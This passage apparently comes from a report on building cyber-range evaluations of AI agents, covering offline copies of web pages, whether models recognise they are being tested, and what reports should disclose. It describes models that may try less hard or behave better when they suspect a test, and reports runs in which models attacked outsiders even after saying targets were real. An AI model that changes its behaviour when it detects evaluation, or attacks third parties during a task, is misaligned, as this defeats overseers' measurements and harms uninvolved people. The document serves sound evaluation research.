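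Evaluators can let an agent do open-source research without internet access by putting copies of public pages inside the range. For Larkmoor, they would need to write the firm's website, some staff profiles and a few news stories, and add a search engine. They could include real software manuals and a copy of a vulnerability database. A local store of security tools would also remove the reason AISI gave for connecting its agents to the internet in July 2026.

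The copies would go out of date, and the agent couldn't learn about a flaw published after the evaluators made the copies. Pages about real people would also raise privacy problems. Offline copies still seem worth using for most tests that start outside, because they restore some of the reconnaissance and keep a confused agent away from real companies.

### Whether a model recognises the test

Artificial clues might also let a model work out that it is in a test. A firm whose accounts all date from the same week, or whose only interesting file is called "passwords", would make a human tester suspicious. A model that suspects a test might try less hard or behave better than it otherwise would. It might also try harder, because a test usually has a solution and a real network may not.

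In most of Järviniemi and colleagues' simulated challenges, GPT-6 Astra said that the results it received were fabricated. It still tried to attack outsiders in about a third of all runs, so frequent suspicion didn't reliably prevent these attempts. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned a test and attacked outsiders more often, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't show how suspicion affects behaviour.

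The same researchers' experiment with added evidence is more informative because it changed what Mythos 5 believed. The model continued its attack even when it said, if asked, that the target was a real person, so its stated belief had little effect on its actions in that situation. The experiment covered only one model at one moment in an attack, and it tested willingness to attack an outsider rather than skill.

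Neither experiment tested whether artificial starting information changes a capability score. Evaluators could test this by running the same model in two versions of a range with the same machines, flaws and useful clues. Only one version would have obvious signs of a test, such as identical account dates. Evaluators could then compare the success rates and count how often the model mentions a test in its reasoning. The difference in success rates would matter more, because the count would miss runs in which the model suspects a test without writing it down.

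Removing artificial details may not remove a model's suspicion, since Mythos 5 took even a correct date as a sign of staging. Evaluators therefore shouldn't assume that a model believes a range is real just because people find it convincing.

### What a report should disclose

Evaluators may have good reasons to keep some details private, since a published solution can end up in the training data of later models. CBEST shows that a report can be useful without them. Before the testers' report goes to the regulator, the bank's side removes staff names, server names and technical evidence, but the report still describes how far the testers got in each scenario. An AI evaluation could withhold the same kinds of detail and still disclose:

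- the claim that the test is meant to support, and the attacker it represents
- the agent's instructions, including the permitted targets and any hints or encouragement
- the machine where the agent starts, what it can reach from there, and how the evaluators checked this
- the number and type of credentials, how many of them work, and whether the accounts require a second factor
- what the agent knows about the target at the start, and what it can look up during the run
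- the steps of a real attack that the start leaves out
- any help during a run, with separate results for runs that received it
- the budget, the number of runs and successes from each start, and a confidence interval
- faults in the range, refusals by the model, and runs that the evaluators excluded.
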